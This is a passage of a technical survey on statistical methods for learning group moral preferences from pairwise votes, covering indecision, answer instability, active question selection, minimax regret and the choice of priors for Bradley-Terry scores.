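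In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of indecision: the options may be too close in value, both may be good or both bad, or each may be better in some respect. They fitted the models to 20 answers per person and tested them on another 20. The most successful explanation, closeness in value, gave the best fit for only 27% of those who used the coin. A small neural network gave the best fit for 28%. It matched the answers it was fitted to almost perfectly, but its median performance on new answers was slightly worse than that of a model that ignored the patients.

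Flanigan and Si used simulated people to estimate the error that forced answers cause. When indecisive, they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The error in the fitted weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On typical cases the resulting decisions were still nearly optimal, losing at most 2.6% of the difference between the best and worst choices. On the worst cases the loss was between 17% and 39%.

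Allowing the simulated people to report indecision made learning much faster. A vote for A shows only that the weighted difference between the options favours A. A report of indecision gives more information about the weights because it limits the size of that difference, or of the evidence on both sides. At a moderate level of indecision, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people always decided exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes and 0.34 when the analyst discarded indecisive answers. Whether people distinguished conflict from indifference made almost no difference.

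These gains assume that people report indecision accurately. At the most extreme level of indecision, ideal forced answers worked better than letting people say they were undecided. Flanigan and Si note that real people might use the undecided option to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit of this option might be smaller if the computer had not chosen the questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that how much choosing the questions helps with moral preferences depends on the modelling assumptions and on how much people's answers vary.

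### When the same person answers differently

Most surveys ask each moral question once, so they can't show whether people would give the same answer again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) repeated six kidney allocation dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the order of the patients and their features to make the questions harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants in the analysis, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the three questions where nearly everyone agreed. On the three contested questions they gave it 86% to 88% of the time, and five people never changed an answer.

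Instability of this size makes a group look more evenly divided than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 people usually favour patient A, 40 usually favour B, and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time. A single survey would then give, on average, about 57 votes for A. A larger sample would reduce the random variation around 57% but not move the figure back to 60%. The analyst has to correct for this bias using an estimate of how often people depart from their usual answer.

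The Bradley-Terry model already predicts that people will answer less consistently when two options have similar scores, and the data partly support this. Boerstler and colleagues found that, on the contested questions, people changed their answers more often when their fitted scores for the two patients were closer. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, since people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice.

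They also fitted a separate model to each 60-question session. Two models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs of patients. They then simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error, and two models of the same simulated person agreed on 89%. So about 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement could come from fitting a model to one session's answers, even if nobody had wavered. This estimate is rough because some rules are harder to recover from 60 answers than others.

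A changed answer may be noise or a real change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), named for these two possibilities, is about aligning AI with human feedback that is unstable over time. Boerstler and colleagues' measure of stability does not distinguish between them. Someone who picks A in five sessions and then B in the next five scores 50%, and so does someone who alternates throughout. The analyst should average all ten answers if the changes are noise, but should probably use only the last five if the person has changed her mind.

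### Telling values from errors

A response model divides behaviour into what people value and the errors they make in acting on it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot justify any such division, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

In a Bradley-Terry model with sensitivity k, the chance of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − b))), where a and b are the scores of A and B. If k = 1 and A scores 1.1 points more than B, people choose A 75% of the time. They also choose A 75% of the time if k = −1 and A scores 1.1 points less than B, but then they prefer B and usually pick the option they like less. Reversing the signs of k and all the scores leaves the predictions for every possible vote unchanged, so the two versions are not identifiable from votes.

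A prior that favours simpler explanations barely helps, because the versions differ only by two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general argument, measuring a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd, such as that she has no values and just behaves that way, or that she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she did. An explanation with ordinary human values and biases is likely to need a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst must add assumptions about what people value or how they err, because these cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

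One reply is that we need only assume that people choose what they prefer more often than not, which almost everyone would accept. This assumption makes k positive and rules out the reversed version. It answers the absurd cases well, and analysts already make it when they use Bradley-Terry. But it doesn't settle whether a tendency that most voters share is one of their values or a common mistake. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the penalty for swerving could reflect a moral objection to intervening or a bias towards doing nothing. The votes give the same penalty either way, but a car should act on it only if it reflects a value.

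Another reply is to collect evidence besides the votes. Kim and colleagues found that people take longer over dilemmas their model scores as close, so response times could help to measure the strength of a preference, but not its direction, because reversing both signs leaves close questions close. Asking people to reconsider might be more useful. Boerstler and colleagues showed participants in their larger study the choice they were about to make and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials on the repeated questions, which suggests that misclicks were rare. This can't rule out biases that people don't notice in themselves, and treating the reconsidered answer as better assumes that reflection brings people closer to their values.

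## Choosing how many votes to collect and which questions to ask

Besides choosing a response model, the analyst must decide how many questions to ask each person, which can matter more than the number of people. If everyone votes only once, some facts about the group can't be learned from the votes even when millions vote, so the prior determines what the analyst concludes about them.

### Who loses on both policies

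Suppose a city is considering two policies, A and B. A large random sample votes 50–50 on A, and a separate sample votes 50–50 on B. If the city adopts both policies, the share of people who oppose both could be anything from 0% to 50%.

| How opinions on A and B go together | Support both | Support only A | Support only B | Oppose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone supports exactly one | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
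| Opinions are unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Everyone supports both or neither | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

All three rows predict the same votes from separate samples. The average person also gets one of the two outcomes she wanted in every row, so an analyst who cares only about the average doesn't need to know which row is true, but an analyst who is worried about a group that always loses does.

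An analyst who assumes that opinions on A and B are unrelated will report that 25% of people lose on both. That assumption is often poor for moral questions, because someone who opposes one policy may oppose the other for the same reason. A prior over the four types of people allows for such a link, but separate votes on each policy cannot correct what the prior assumes about it. If the analyst starts by treating every division of the city among the four types as equally likely, and the votes then show that both policies split 50–50, the share who lose on both is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Further votes of the same kind will never narrow that range. A prior with ten phantom voters of each type gives a 95% range of about 17% to 33%, but the extra precision comes entirely from the phantom voters.

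More lopsided votes leave less room for the prior. If 90% of people support each policy, at most 10% can oppose both.

To find the answer, the analyst has to ask the same people about both policies. When each policy splits 50–50, as many people oppose both as support both, so the share who lose on both is half the share who give the same answer twice. If 80 out of 100 people give the same answer twice, the estimate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This doesn't require extra votes, since 1,000 votes give 500 on each policy whether 1,000 people answer one question each or 500 people answer both. However, answering the first question may influence the answer to the second, and the analyst has to record which answers came from the same person, which isn't possible if the votes are pooled anonymously.

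### What one vote per person reveals

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for options described by features in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. As in the additive models above, each voter's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features. We can picture her weights as an arrow, or vector, and a question as another arrow, equal to the first option's features minus the second's. A voter who makes no errors picks the first option whenever the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees.

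If there are only two features, we can draw youth as east and being female as north. A voter who favours the young and doesn't care about sex has a unit weight vector pointing east. If she answers questions in random directions, she says yes to everything in the eastern half of the compass. The northward and southward parts of those directions cancel, so their average points due east. If the analyst records each yes as the direction of the question and each no as zero, the average over all questions is 1/π, or about 0.32, times her weight vector.

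The same is true of every other voter. The analyst can therefore ask each person one random question, average the results across people and multiply by π to estimate the group's average weight vector. With more features, only the multiplier changes. Because utilities are weighted sums, the analyst can use the average vector alone to calculate the average utility of any option, including options that never appeared in a question.

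The number of voters needed to estimate the average preference vector from one vote each grows in proportion to the number of features, and halving the error takes four times as many voters. Even with two features, the typical error with 20 voters is about 0.5, for a vector whose length is at most 1. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,000 voters. One vote per person is therefore enough to identify the average given enough voters, but with a small sample the estimate will depend heavily on the prior.

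One vote per person will not reveal the spread around that average, however many people vote. One town might be divided over age, with half the voters favouring the young, half favouring the old, and nobody caring about sex. Another might be divided over sex, with half favouring females, half favouring males, and nobody caring about age. If indifferent voters choose at random, every question splits both towns 50–50, and the average weight vector is zero in both. Yet a rule that spares the young would please half of the first town and anger the other half, while nobody in the second town would mind.

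We can tell the towns apart by asking each person two questions. The first is a choice between saving a girl and an old man, and the second is between a boy and an old woman. In the town divided over age, everyone who saves the girl also saves the boy, whereas in the town divided over sex they save the old woman.

### Why two votes are enough

The spread of a weight across voters depends on the average of its square. Each answer to a random question gives a very noisy but unbiased estimate of the voter's weight on age. Multiplying two such estimates from the same voter gives, on average, the square of her weight. Multiplying estimates from two different voters gives, on average, only the square of the group's average weight, which the analyst could already learn from single votes.

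By the same reasoning, three answers per person identify averages of cubes, and so on. But Ge and colleagues also prove that two answers per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weight vectors. Their proof uses the fact that reversing a question just turns a yes into a no. Single answers therefore identify the averages of odd powers of the weights, which change sign when the weights do, but not the averages of even powers. Every even power is the product of two odd powers (the fourth is the first times the third), so two answers from the same voter, one for each factor, identify the even averages too.

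The spread of people's utilities matters to anyone who wants to avoid divisive choices. Ge and colleagues consider a score that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Suppose one option has an average utility of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60, while another has 0.25 and 0.10. If the analyst subtracts half the standard deviation, the scores are 0 and 0.20, so the option with the lower average wins. Under the paper's guarantees, halving the error in this score takes sixteen times as many voters, compared with four times as many for the average.

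Finer details of the distribution may be impractical to estimate. For averages of fourth powers, the number of voters guaranteed to be enough grows with the square of the number of features if each voter answers four questions, and with roughly the 14th power if each answers two. These are upper bounds, so the number actually needed may be much lower.

A single question per person can also identify the whole distribution if it asks how strong the person's preference is. For example, half of the town divided over age would say they strongly prefer to save a young man over an old man, but nobody in the town divided over sex would. This works for almost any threshold of "strongly", provided it is the same for everyone. Ge and colleagues do not say how many voters it would take, and they acknowledge that intensity is hard to ask about well in practice.

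### What the result assumes

The impossibility result holds even if the analyst can ask about any direction, so it also holds for every shorter list of questions. The positive results hold only under much stronger conditions.

Utilities must be weighted sums of the listed features. This rules out preferences about a whole decision rule and interactions between features, such as a weaker preference for humans over animals when the humans are criminals. Without this assumption, two votes per person are not enough. Suppose the city adds a third policy, C, each policy splits voters 50–50, and people's opinions on any two are unrelated. The share who oppose all three could be anything from 0% to 25%, and measuring it requires some people to vote on all three.

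Every voter's weight vector must also have the same length. Doubling all of a person's weights doesn't change any of her votes if she makes no errors, so the analyst has to choose the length. But choosing the same length for everyone removes differences in strength of feeling, so someone whose life depends on the decision counts the same as someone who barely cares. With only one feature, each person's weight is either +1 or −1, and maximising average utility is the same as majority rule.

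The voters must be a random sample of the group. A second vote from each of the Moral Machine's self-selected visitors would show how much preferences vary among visitors, not among the public. People who drop out after one question could cause a similar problem, even in a survey that starts with a random sample.

The analyst must be able to ask questions in any direction, and the simple averaging method picks directions at random. A fixed questionnaire doesn't allow this, and features that count whole numbers of people allow it only approximately. Some directions would require strange or impossible cases, such as a toddler with a criminal record. Ge and colleagues leave open what analysts can learn from a restricted set of questions.

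The results also hold for voters who make errors, as in the Bradley-Terry model, if each voter's errors on the two questions are independent. A voter who always clicks the left-hand option violates this condition. If the same kind of option always appears on the left, the analyst will mistake that voter's habit for a strong moral view.

### Asking the most informative question

Random questions waste votes when the analyst can already predict the answers. Active learning instead uses the answers so far to choose the next question. A common version, which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011, picks the question with the highest expected information:

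expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer given the preferences)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the analyst's uncertainty about the answer under the current posterior. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the analyst knew the voter's preferences, because people sometimes make mistakes. Subtracting it keeps the analyst from choosing questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the voter would be guessing.

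Suppose an analyst thinks a voter is equally likely to care only about age, favoring the young, or only about sex, favoring females, and that the voter follows this preference 90% of the time. Asking the voter to choose between a boy and an old woman gives 0.53 bits of information about which preference the voter has, because the two theories predict opposite choices. Asking about a girl and an old man gives no information, because both theories predict the girl. Asking about two nearly identical men also gives none, because both theories predict a coin flip.

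A wrong prior can make the most useful question look uninformative. Suppose the analyst is instead 99% sure that only age matters, but can't tell whether the voter's concern for the young extends to younger adults. If it does, the voter would save a man of 30 over a man of 60 in 90% of cases. If it doesn't, the voter would do so in 50%. The analyst expects a question about the two men to yield 0.15 bits of information and a question about the boy and the old woman to yield only 0.02, so the analyst asks about the two men.

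If the voter cares only about sex, three votes for the old woman over the boy would turn odds of 99 to 1 against that theory into odds of about 7 to 1 in its favour. The analyst would eventually ask this question, because further answers about the two men would soon stop being informative, but a short survey might end first. An analyst whose model leaves out sex altogether will never ask a question to test whether it matters.

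Choosing questions this way doesn't bias the posterior if the model and prior are right, because the choice depends only on answers the analyst already has. But if either is wrong, the analyst may collect little of the evidence that would reveal the error.

### Simulated people who violate the assumptions

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* compares active learning with random questions on simulated people. In most tests, each person scored options as a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. One active method picked the question expected to give the most information, and a simpler one picked the comparison that the current model scored as closest to a tie. The paper measured how often the fitted weights gave the same answer as the person on 1,000 new comparisons. When people were consistent and the model was right, both active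 methods beat random questions.

In one set of tests, people changed their preferences partway through. Some started to consider only the feature that had mattered most, some went from considering one feature to considering all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the expected-information method usually recovered. For example, when people narrowed to one feature after ten questions, the method overtook random questions within another ten. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. Outdated answers distorted the fitted weights under every method, but under active learning they also distorted the choice of new questions. Milder changes, such as narrowing from all features to the top four, did little harm.

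Other tests used a model that didn't match how people made decisions. Some people followed a short series of if-then rules, some gave weight to combinations of features, and some considered features missing from the analyst's list. Active learning kept an advantage when people used only a few combinations relative to the number of features. As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell for all methods and the advantage shrank. When people followed if-then rules about a small number of features, active learning did about as well as random questions or worse.

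The effect of noise depended on its source. If people had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing the two totals, the expected-information method beat random questions even with a lot of noise. The simpler method lost its advantage, perhaps because it selects near-ties, where such errors are most common. If people's weights varied from question to question, neither active method did noticeably better than random questions at almost any level of noise. People change their answers when surveys repeat difficult moral questions, but that alone doesn't show which kind of noise is responsible.

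These results support active learning when preferences are fairly stable, the model is roughly right and the list of features is short. They come entirely from simulated people, mostly with linear preferences, so they can't show how often real moral preferences meet those conditions. According to the paper, possible remedies include giving less weight to early answers or letting the model include combinations of features, but most require knowing the problem in advance.

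Randomly chosen questions require more votes than actively chosen ones when the model's assumptions hold. But their selection doesn't depend on those assumptions, so the answers are more useful to a later analyst with a different model. A sensible compromise is to choose most questions actively and reserve some random ones for testing the model's predictions.

### Minimizing the worst case

Calculating expected information requires a probability for every possible set of preferences. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, avoid these probabilities by considering the worst case. They treat each voter's answers as part of a complete ranking and consider every way of filling in the rest. The maximum regret of an option is the largest amount by which its score could fall short of the winner's. The analyst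 provisionally picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, then asks questions that could reduce that regret.

Suppose three voters are choosing between options X, Y and Z, and the voting rule gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Two voters have said they prefer X to Y, and the other prefers Y to Z. X could fall at most 3 points short of the winner, compared with 5 for Y and 6 for Z, so X is the provisional choice. This largest possible shortfall is an option's maximum regret. X falls 3 points short when Z wins, so the natural next question is whether voters prefer X to Z. If the two voters who prefer X to Y also prefer X to Z, the maximum regret of X drops to zero, meaning X is certain to win or tie. This takes five of the nine comparisons in the complete rankings.

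Avoiding a prior in this way doesn't make the result neutral. *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, an earlier paper by Lu and Boutilier, gives an example of how cautious the method can be. In it, 41 voters each approve two options. Ten approve X and Y, ten approve Y and Z, and each of the other 21 approves X or Z or both, but not Y. Y therefore has exactly 20 approvals, while X and Z could each have between 10 and 31. At least one of them must have 21 or more, so Y cannot win. The method still picks Y, because Y will fall at most 11 approvals short of the winner, while X or Z could fall 21 short. An analyst who wanted to maximise the expected score, and whose prior treated X and Z alike, would expect each of them to get at least 20.5 approvals and would pick one of them.

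The method also treats every answer as final, so a misclick permanently rules out the voter's true ranking. This is a serious weakness for contested moral questions. A Bayesian analyst who allows for errors can recover from a misclick as more answers arrive.

In the worst case, many voting rules need nearly complete rankings to determine a winner. But in experiments with random and real data, Lu and Boutilier found good and often optimal winners after voters had revealed a relatively small part of their preferences. This partial information can be enough because the analyst only has to choose from a fixed list, not predict votes on new options.

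## Setting a prior on the scores of the options

To predict votes on new pairs, and not just pick a winner from a fixed list, an analyst needs a score for every option. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to only a few votes often gives no finite scores. Analysts usually fix this by putting a prior on the scores, but the strength of the prior can change which option ranks first.

### When maximum likelihood fails

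Suppose people cast a total of three votes, one on each pair of three options, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Raising A's score always makes these votes more probable, and so does lowering C's, so there is no finite maximum likelihood estimate. Six of the eight possible results have this form. The other two are cycles, in which each option wins once and loses once, and the estimate gives all three the same score.

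Ford (1957) showed that finite maximum likelihood estimates exist exactly when, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. The condition fails if an option never loses or never wins, or if one group wins every comparison with the other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives an example with four options. Option 1 beats option 2 in two votes out of three, option 4 beats option 3 in two out of three, and the only other vote is a win for option 1 over option 4. Maximum likelihood makes the leader of each pair twice as strong as the other option, but puts an infinite gap between the pairs on the basis of one vote.

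Infinite scores also don't reflect the amount of evidence behind them. Newman points out in *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) that any option that has won all its comparisons gets the same infinite score, whether it won 2 out of 2 or 200 out of 200.

Large datasets usually meet Ford's condition if the comparisons are well connected, as Fang and colleagues require, but small datasets often don't. With five options and one vote on each of the ten pairs, the condition would fail 47% of the time even if the voters flipped coins, and it fails more often when they agree with one another.

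A separate problem arises when no votes link two groups of options. Suppose one survey asks whether to save a child or an adult, and another asks whether to save a dog or a cat. The gap between the groups is not identifiable from such data, which, as Yan notes, give no basis for ranking the options in one group against those in the other.

### Four priors on the scores

Each standard remedy adds a penalty to the log-likelihood. In the table, s is an option's score, p is its chance of beating an option with a score of zero, and P is the chance that one option in a pair beats the other.

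| Prior | Term added to the log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution on each score, with standard deviation σ (ridge penalty) | −s² / (2σ²), summed over options |
| Logistic distribution on each score | ln p + ln(1 − p), summed over options |
| r phantom wins and r phantom losses against a fixed reference | r × (ln p + ln(1 − p)), summed over options |
| d pseudo-votes each way between every pair | d × (ln P + ln(1 − P)), summed over pairs |

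*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) gives a simple justification for the logistic prior. If we know nothing about an option, we might treat its chance p of beating an average option, which has a score of zero, as equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Converting that flat distribution to the scale of scores gives a logistic distribution, whose height at any score is p × (1 − p). This is also the probability of one win and one loss against an average option, so the prior has the same effect as adding those two votes to the data.

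Phantom votes generalise this to any number r, including fractions. They satisfy Ford's condition automatically, because every option has both beaten the reference and lost to it. Pseudo-votes satisfy it too, by giving every option a fractional win and a fractional loss against every other option.

Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, shows that the priors are nearly equivalent when scores are close to zero. In that range, r phantom votes each way act like a normal prior with variance 2/r, and d pseudo-votes each way among J options act like d × J phantom votes. Glickman's baseball data support this. For the 30 major-league teams of 2025, cross-validation chose 40 phantom wins and 40 phantom losses per team with the phantom method, and 1.26 pseudo-wins and 1.26 pseudo-losses per pair with the pseudo-game method. The latter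 is equivalent to about 38 phantom wins and 38 phantom losses per team (1.26 × 30), close to the 40 chosen directly.

The ridge penalty pulls harder than phantom votes on scores far from zero, because its pull grows in proportion to the score, while the pull of phantom votes can never exceed that of r lost votes. With r = 1 and the matching normal prior, an option that wins its only vote against the reference has an estimated chance of winning of 67% with phantom votes and 66% with the ridge penalty. After 100 wins out of 100, the estimates are 99% and 98%, so the estimated chance of losing is twice as high with the ridge penalty. Phantom votes therefore distort the result less when people really are almost unanimous, as in a choice between a person and a cat.

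All four priors give finite scores to the child, the adult, the dog and the cat, which can be worse than giving no scores. Suppose nine in ten voters save the child over the adult, and nine in ten save the dog over the cat. By symmetry, every prior in the table gives the child and the dog the same score, so the fitted model predicts an even split between them. Adding a million votes to each survey in the same proportions would not change this prediction. Yan proposes adding pseudo-votes only to pairs that people have compared. This prevents infinite scores within a connected group but gives no comparison between the child and the dog, which seems more appropriate because no votes link them.

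### What a single win should imply

Few people have an opinion about the right value of d, but they may have one about votes. Glickman therefore asks the analyst to imagine that A has beaten B once and that nothing else is known about either. How likely is A to win the next comparison? With d pseudo-votes each way, A has 1 + d wins out of 1 + 2d, so the answer q fixes the strength of the prior:

q = (1 + d) / (1 + 2d), which gives d = (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

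An analyst who thinks one win should imply a 75% chance of another would set d to 0.5. A 60% chance gives d = 2, and a 99% chance gives d = 1/98, which is almost no prior.

The rule assumes that A and B are the only options. Each additional option adds pseudo-votes comparing it with A and with B, and these pull the scores of A and B together even if nobody votes on the new option. With d = 1, after A beats B once, the predicted chance that A beats B again is 67% with two options, 62% with three and 52% with twenty. An analyst who sets d from the two-option formula and then fits a long list will get a much stronger prior than intended.

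Phantom votes avoid this because an option that nobody has voted on is linked only to the reference. The same formula, with r in place of d, gives an option's chance of beating the reference again after beating it once. After one win over another ordinary option, the chance of beating that option again is somewhat higher (74% instead of 67% when r = 1), because both scores are uncertain and can move apart.

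### A prior that reverses the order

Suppose the analyst compares every option with the same reference case, whose score is fixed at zero. Option A wins 2 votes out of 2, perhaps because the analyst added it late, and option B wins 9 out of 10. With r phantom wins and r phantom losses each, their estimated chances of beating the reference are

A: (2 + r) / (2 + 2r)  B: (9 + r) / (10 + 2r)

The two are equal when r = 1/3. Below that A leads, and above it B leads.

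| Phantom votes each way (r) | A, 2 of 2 | B, 9 of 10 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | A |
| 0.1 | 95% | 89% | A |
| 1/3 | 87.5% | 87.5% | tie |
| 1/2 | 83% | 86% | B |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | B |
| 5 | 58% | 70% | B |

In terms of Glickman's question, setting r at 1/3 means that an option that has beaten the reference once has an 80% chance of beating it again. Someone who thinks the chance is higher should rank A first, and someone who thinks it is lower should rank B first. A normal prior produces the same reversal, with B leading if the standard deviation is below about 2.8.

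The usual choices, r = 1/2 and r = 1, both slightly favour B. Under the logistic prior (r = 1), the posterior probability that B has the higher score is only 60%. That may be enough to choose B if someone has to choose today, but it is a poor reason to announce that the group prefers B.

Adding r votes to each side of a single yes-or-no question moves the estimate towards 50% but never past it, so a symmetric prior can't reverse the majority, however large r is. It can change the order of A and B because they have different numbers of votes. If each had been compared with the reference ten times, the one with more wins would lead at every r.

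Pseudo-votes also cause reversals. In Yan's four-option example, adding 0.1 pseudo-votes each way between every pair ranks option 2 above option 4, while adding 0.5 ranks 4 above 2. Yan's method, which was meant to eliminate such changes, adds votes only to pairs already compared. In this example it gives the same order for every amount tried from 0.001 to 2, but it does not prevent reversals in general. A and B have each been compared only with the reference, so Yan's method adds the same votes as in the table above and the order reverses at the same point.

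### Why rarely compared options move the most

As with a single yes-or-no question, phantom votes matter more when there are few real ones. With r = 1, they make up half of A's total and a sixth of B's, so A falls 25 points, from 100% to 75%, while B falls only 7. Newman's algorithm for fitting the scores has the same effect in the general case, because it gives every option two phantom votes regardless of how many real votes the option has.

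The prior pulls scores towards the middle, so an option that loses both of its two votes ends up at 25%, above one that loses nine out of ten, at 17%. If a survey rarely includes some kind of patient or pedestrian, their fitted score will be near average whatever voters think of them. Active learning can make this worse, because it selects some options for comparison more often than others by design.

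When every option has about the same number of comparisons, a prior mostly pulls the scores closer together. Each team in Glickman's data had a 162-game schedule. Adding forty phantom wins and losses cut the estimated chance that Milwaukee, the top team, would beat Colorado, the bottom one, from 80% to 71%, but barely changed the ranking. Toronto was slightly ahead of Philadelphia without a prior, but slightly behind under all three priors that Glickman tried. With so many games, a prior can only reverse the order of teams that were almost level.

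### The same prior on different scales

The estimates so far are the most probable scores, meaning the peak of the posterior when it is expressed in scores. In the paper on multiple types of comparison, Newman warns that the peak moves if we express the same posterior in strengths. Changing the scale lowers the density where the scale expands and raises it where the scale contracts, so the peak can move even though no probability has changed.

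The shift is large enough to change the order of A and B. All the figures below use the same logistic prior and votes, and are converted into chances of beating the reference.

| Scale on which the analyst finds the peak | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, the exponential of the score | 50% | 75% |
| Score | 75% | 83% |
| Chance of beating the reference | 100% | 90% |

An analyst who ranks options by the peak of the posterior over winning probabilities would put A first, and one who uses the peak over scores would put B first, even though both start from the same prior and votes. Newman treats the scores as fundamental and uses their peak. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the votes justifies choosing it over probabilities. For an option compared only with the reference, the peak score gives a winning probability equal to its posterior mean.

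The probability that B beats A is 60% on every scale, because converting scores into strengths or winning chances never changes which option is higher. When the question is which of two options the group prefers, this probability is safer to report than two peaks.

### Conditions for a fair prior

Whelan compares priors by asking what would be fair in a system that rates sports teams purely on their results, and arrives at four conditions:

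1. Swapping two options leaves the prior unchanged, so none starts with an advantage.
2. Swapping winning and losing leaves the prior unchanged.
3. The prior is a genuine probability distribution, with a total of 1.
4. Dropping an option from the list leaves the prior for the remaining options unchanged.

Independent normal priors with the same mean and standard deviation meet all four conditions, and so do independent logistic priors, including the versions with r phantom votes. A prior flat over all scores fails the third, which is why it can't prevent infinite estimates. Pseudo-votes between every pair fail the fourth, as the fall from 67% to 52% in the single-win example suggests. The Jeffreys prior, which is Beta(1/2, 1/2) for a single yes-or-no question, also fails the fourth. Under it, two options have a 25% chance of splitting two votes evenly, but adding a third option that nobody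 votes on lowers that chance to 22%.

The second condition excludes the Dirichlet distribution, a popular choice that treats the strengths as shares of a fixed total. Even when it treats all options alike, it makes one option being far behind the rest more likely than one being far ahead. This would be awkward for moral questions, because asking "whom should the car save?" and "whom should the car hit?" could lead to different estimates even if every voter gave equivalent answers to both.

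Voting theorists have a similar requirement called neutrality. A voting rule is neutral if swapping two options on every ballot swaps their places in the result. Whelan's first condition makes the fitted scores neutral, but it does not settle the dispute over A and B. A method that ranks B first is neutral because it would rank A first if the two records were exchanged. Neutrality only requires that the options' names not affect the result, so it does not determine how to compare an option with two votes to one with ten. This problem gets less attention in voting theory because voters there usually rank every option.

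The fourth condition resembles Adler's requirement that ideal advisers compare two options based only on how people rank those two, but it is much weaker. Whelan requires only that an option make no difference while nobody votes on it. Once people compare C with A and with B, those votes can and should affect the estimated gap between A and B.

Fixing a real case at zero, as in the example of A and B, treats that case differently from the others. If A and B have independent priors centred on the reference, the typical gap between A and B under the prior is about 1.4 times as large as the gap between either and the reference. The prior therefore fails the first condition if we count the reference as one of the options. Using an invented reference that is not on the list avoids this problem. The real case then gets a score and phantom votes like any other, and the order of A and B still reverses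 at some value of r.

Whelan's conditions suit a league table, where using a team's reputation would be unfair. They are less compelling when the votes are evidence of public opinion and earlier surveys show which option most people favour.

### Putting limits on the scores

Another way to avoid infinite scores is to limit their range, for example to between −2 and 2. This amounts to a prior that is flat inside the limits and zero outside. Unlike phantom votes, it has no effect on A and B unless they reach a limit. No choice of limits puts B ahead of A. With limits at −1 and 1, both reach the upper limit and tie at 73%. At −2 and 2, they tie at 88%. At −3 and 3, B keeps its observed 90% and A leads with 95%.

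Limiting the range of the estimated scores also biases them. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated 25 options with true scores spread evenly from −1 to 1 and five comparisons of every pair. With limits at exactly −1 and 1, the average estimate was too low for the best options and too high for the worst. An option whose true score is 1 will sometimes do better than expected by chance and sometimes worse. Its estimate can fall below 1 but can't rise above it, so the average is below 1.

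Moving the limits out to −2 and 2 removed most of this bias. Wang and colleagues prove that widening the limits by any fixed amount helps. With limits at the edge of the true range, quadrupling the votes per pair may do no better than halve the worst bias. With wider limits, it cuts the guaranteed bound on the bias to roughly a quarter, and the typical error still shrinks as fast as any method allows. Removing the limits would not work, because an option always has some chance of winning every comparison and getting an infinite score.

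These guarantees require many options, many votes and the same number of comparisons for every pair, and they assume that the analyst knows roughly how far apart the true scores are. A small moral survey rarely meets any of these requirements. The reasoning about the limit still applies, though, and is a reason not to set tight limits just because extreme scores look implausible.

### Priors that allow ties

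All the priors above are continuous, so they assign zero probability to two options having exactly the same score. The fitted scores almost always differ, at least in a late decimal place, and sorting them produces a complete ranking even when the votes barely separate the options. An analyst could treat scores within a small distance of each other as tied, but the right distance depends on how many votes each score is based on.

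*Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) uses a prior that allows options to tie. It first draws the number of distinct ranks uniformly from one to the number of options. It then draws how many options share each rank, and finally which ones, again with equal probabilities. Options in the same rank share one score, which has a logistic prior. With three options, the probability is 1/3 that all are tied and 1/18 for each ranking without ties. The most probable ranking therefore separates two options only if the votes outweigh the higher prior probability of a tie.

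In one set of simulations, 50 players belonged to three true ranks. When comparisons were scarce, the method of Morel-Balbi and Kirkley put everyone in a single rank, while Bradley-Terry still ordered all 50. With more comparisons, the method recovered the three ranks, and it needed fewer comparisons when the ranks were further apart. In another set, all 150 players had different true scores, but the method still grouped them when comparisons were few. A shared rank is therefore a sign of weak evidence and does not show that people value the options equally. A shared rank also differs from the indecision that McElfresh and colleagues measured, since voters with strong, opposing views can leave two options tied.

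We can apply the same idea to A and B by giving them a 50% chance of having exactly the same score, and otherwise giving their scores independent logistic priors. After the votes, there is a 68% chance that the scores are equal, a 19% chance that B's is higher, and a 13% chance that A's is higher. The apparent conflict between 2 out of 2 and 9 out of 10 largely disappears, because two options that each win about 85% of the time could easily have produced these records.

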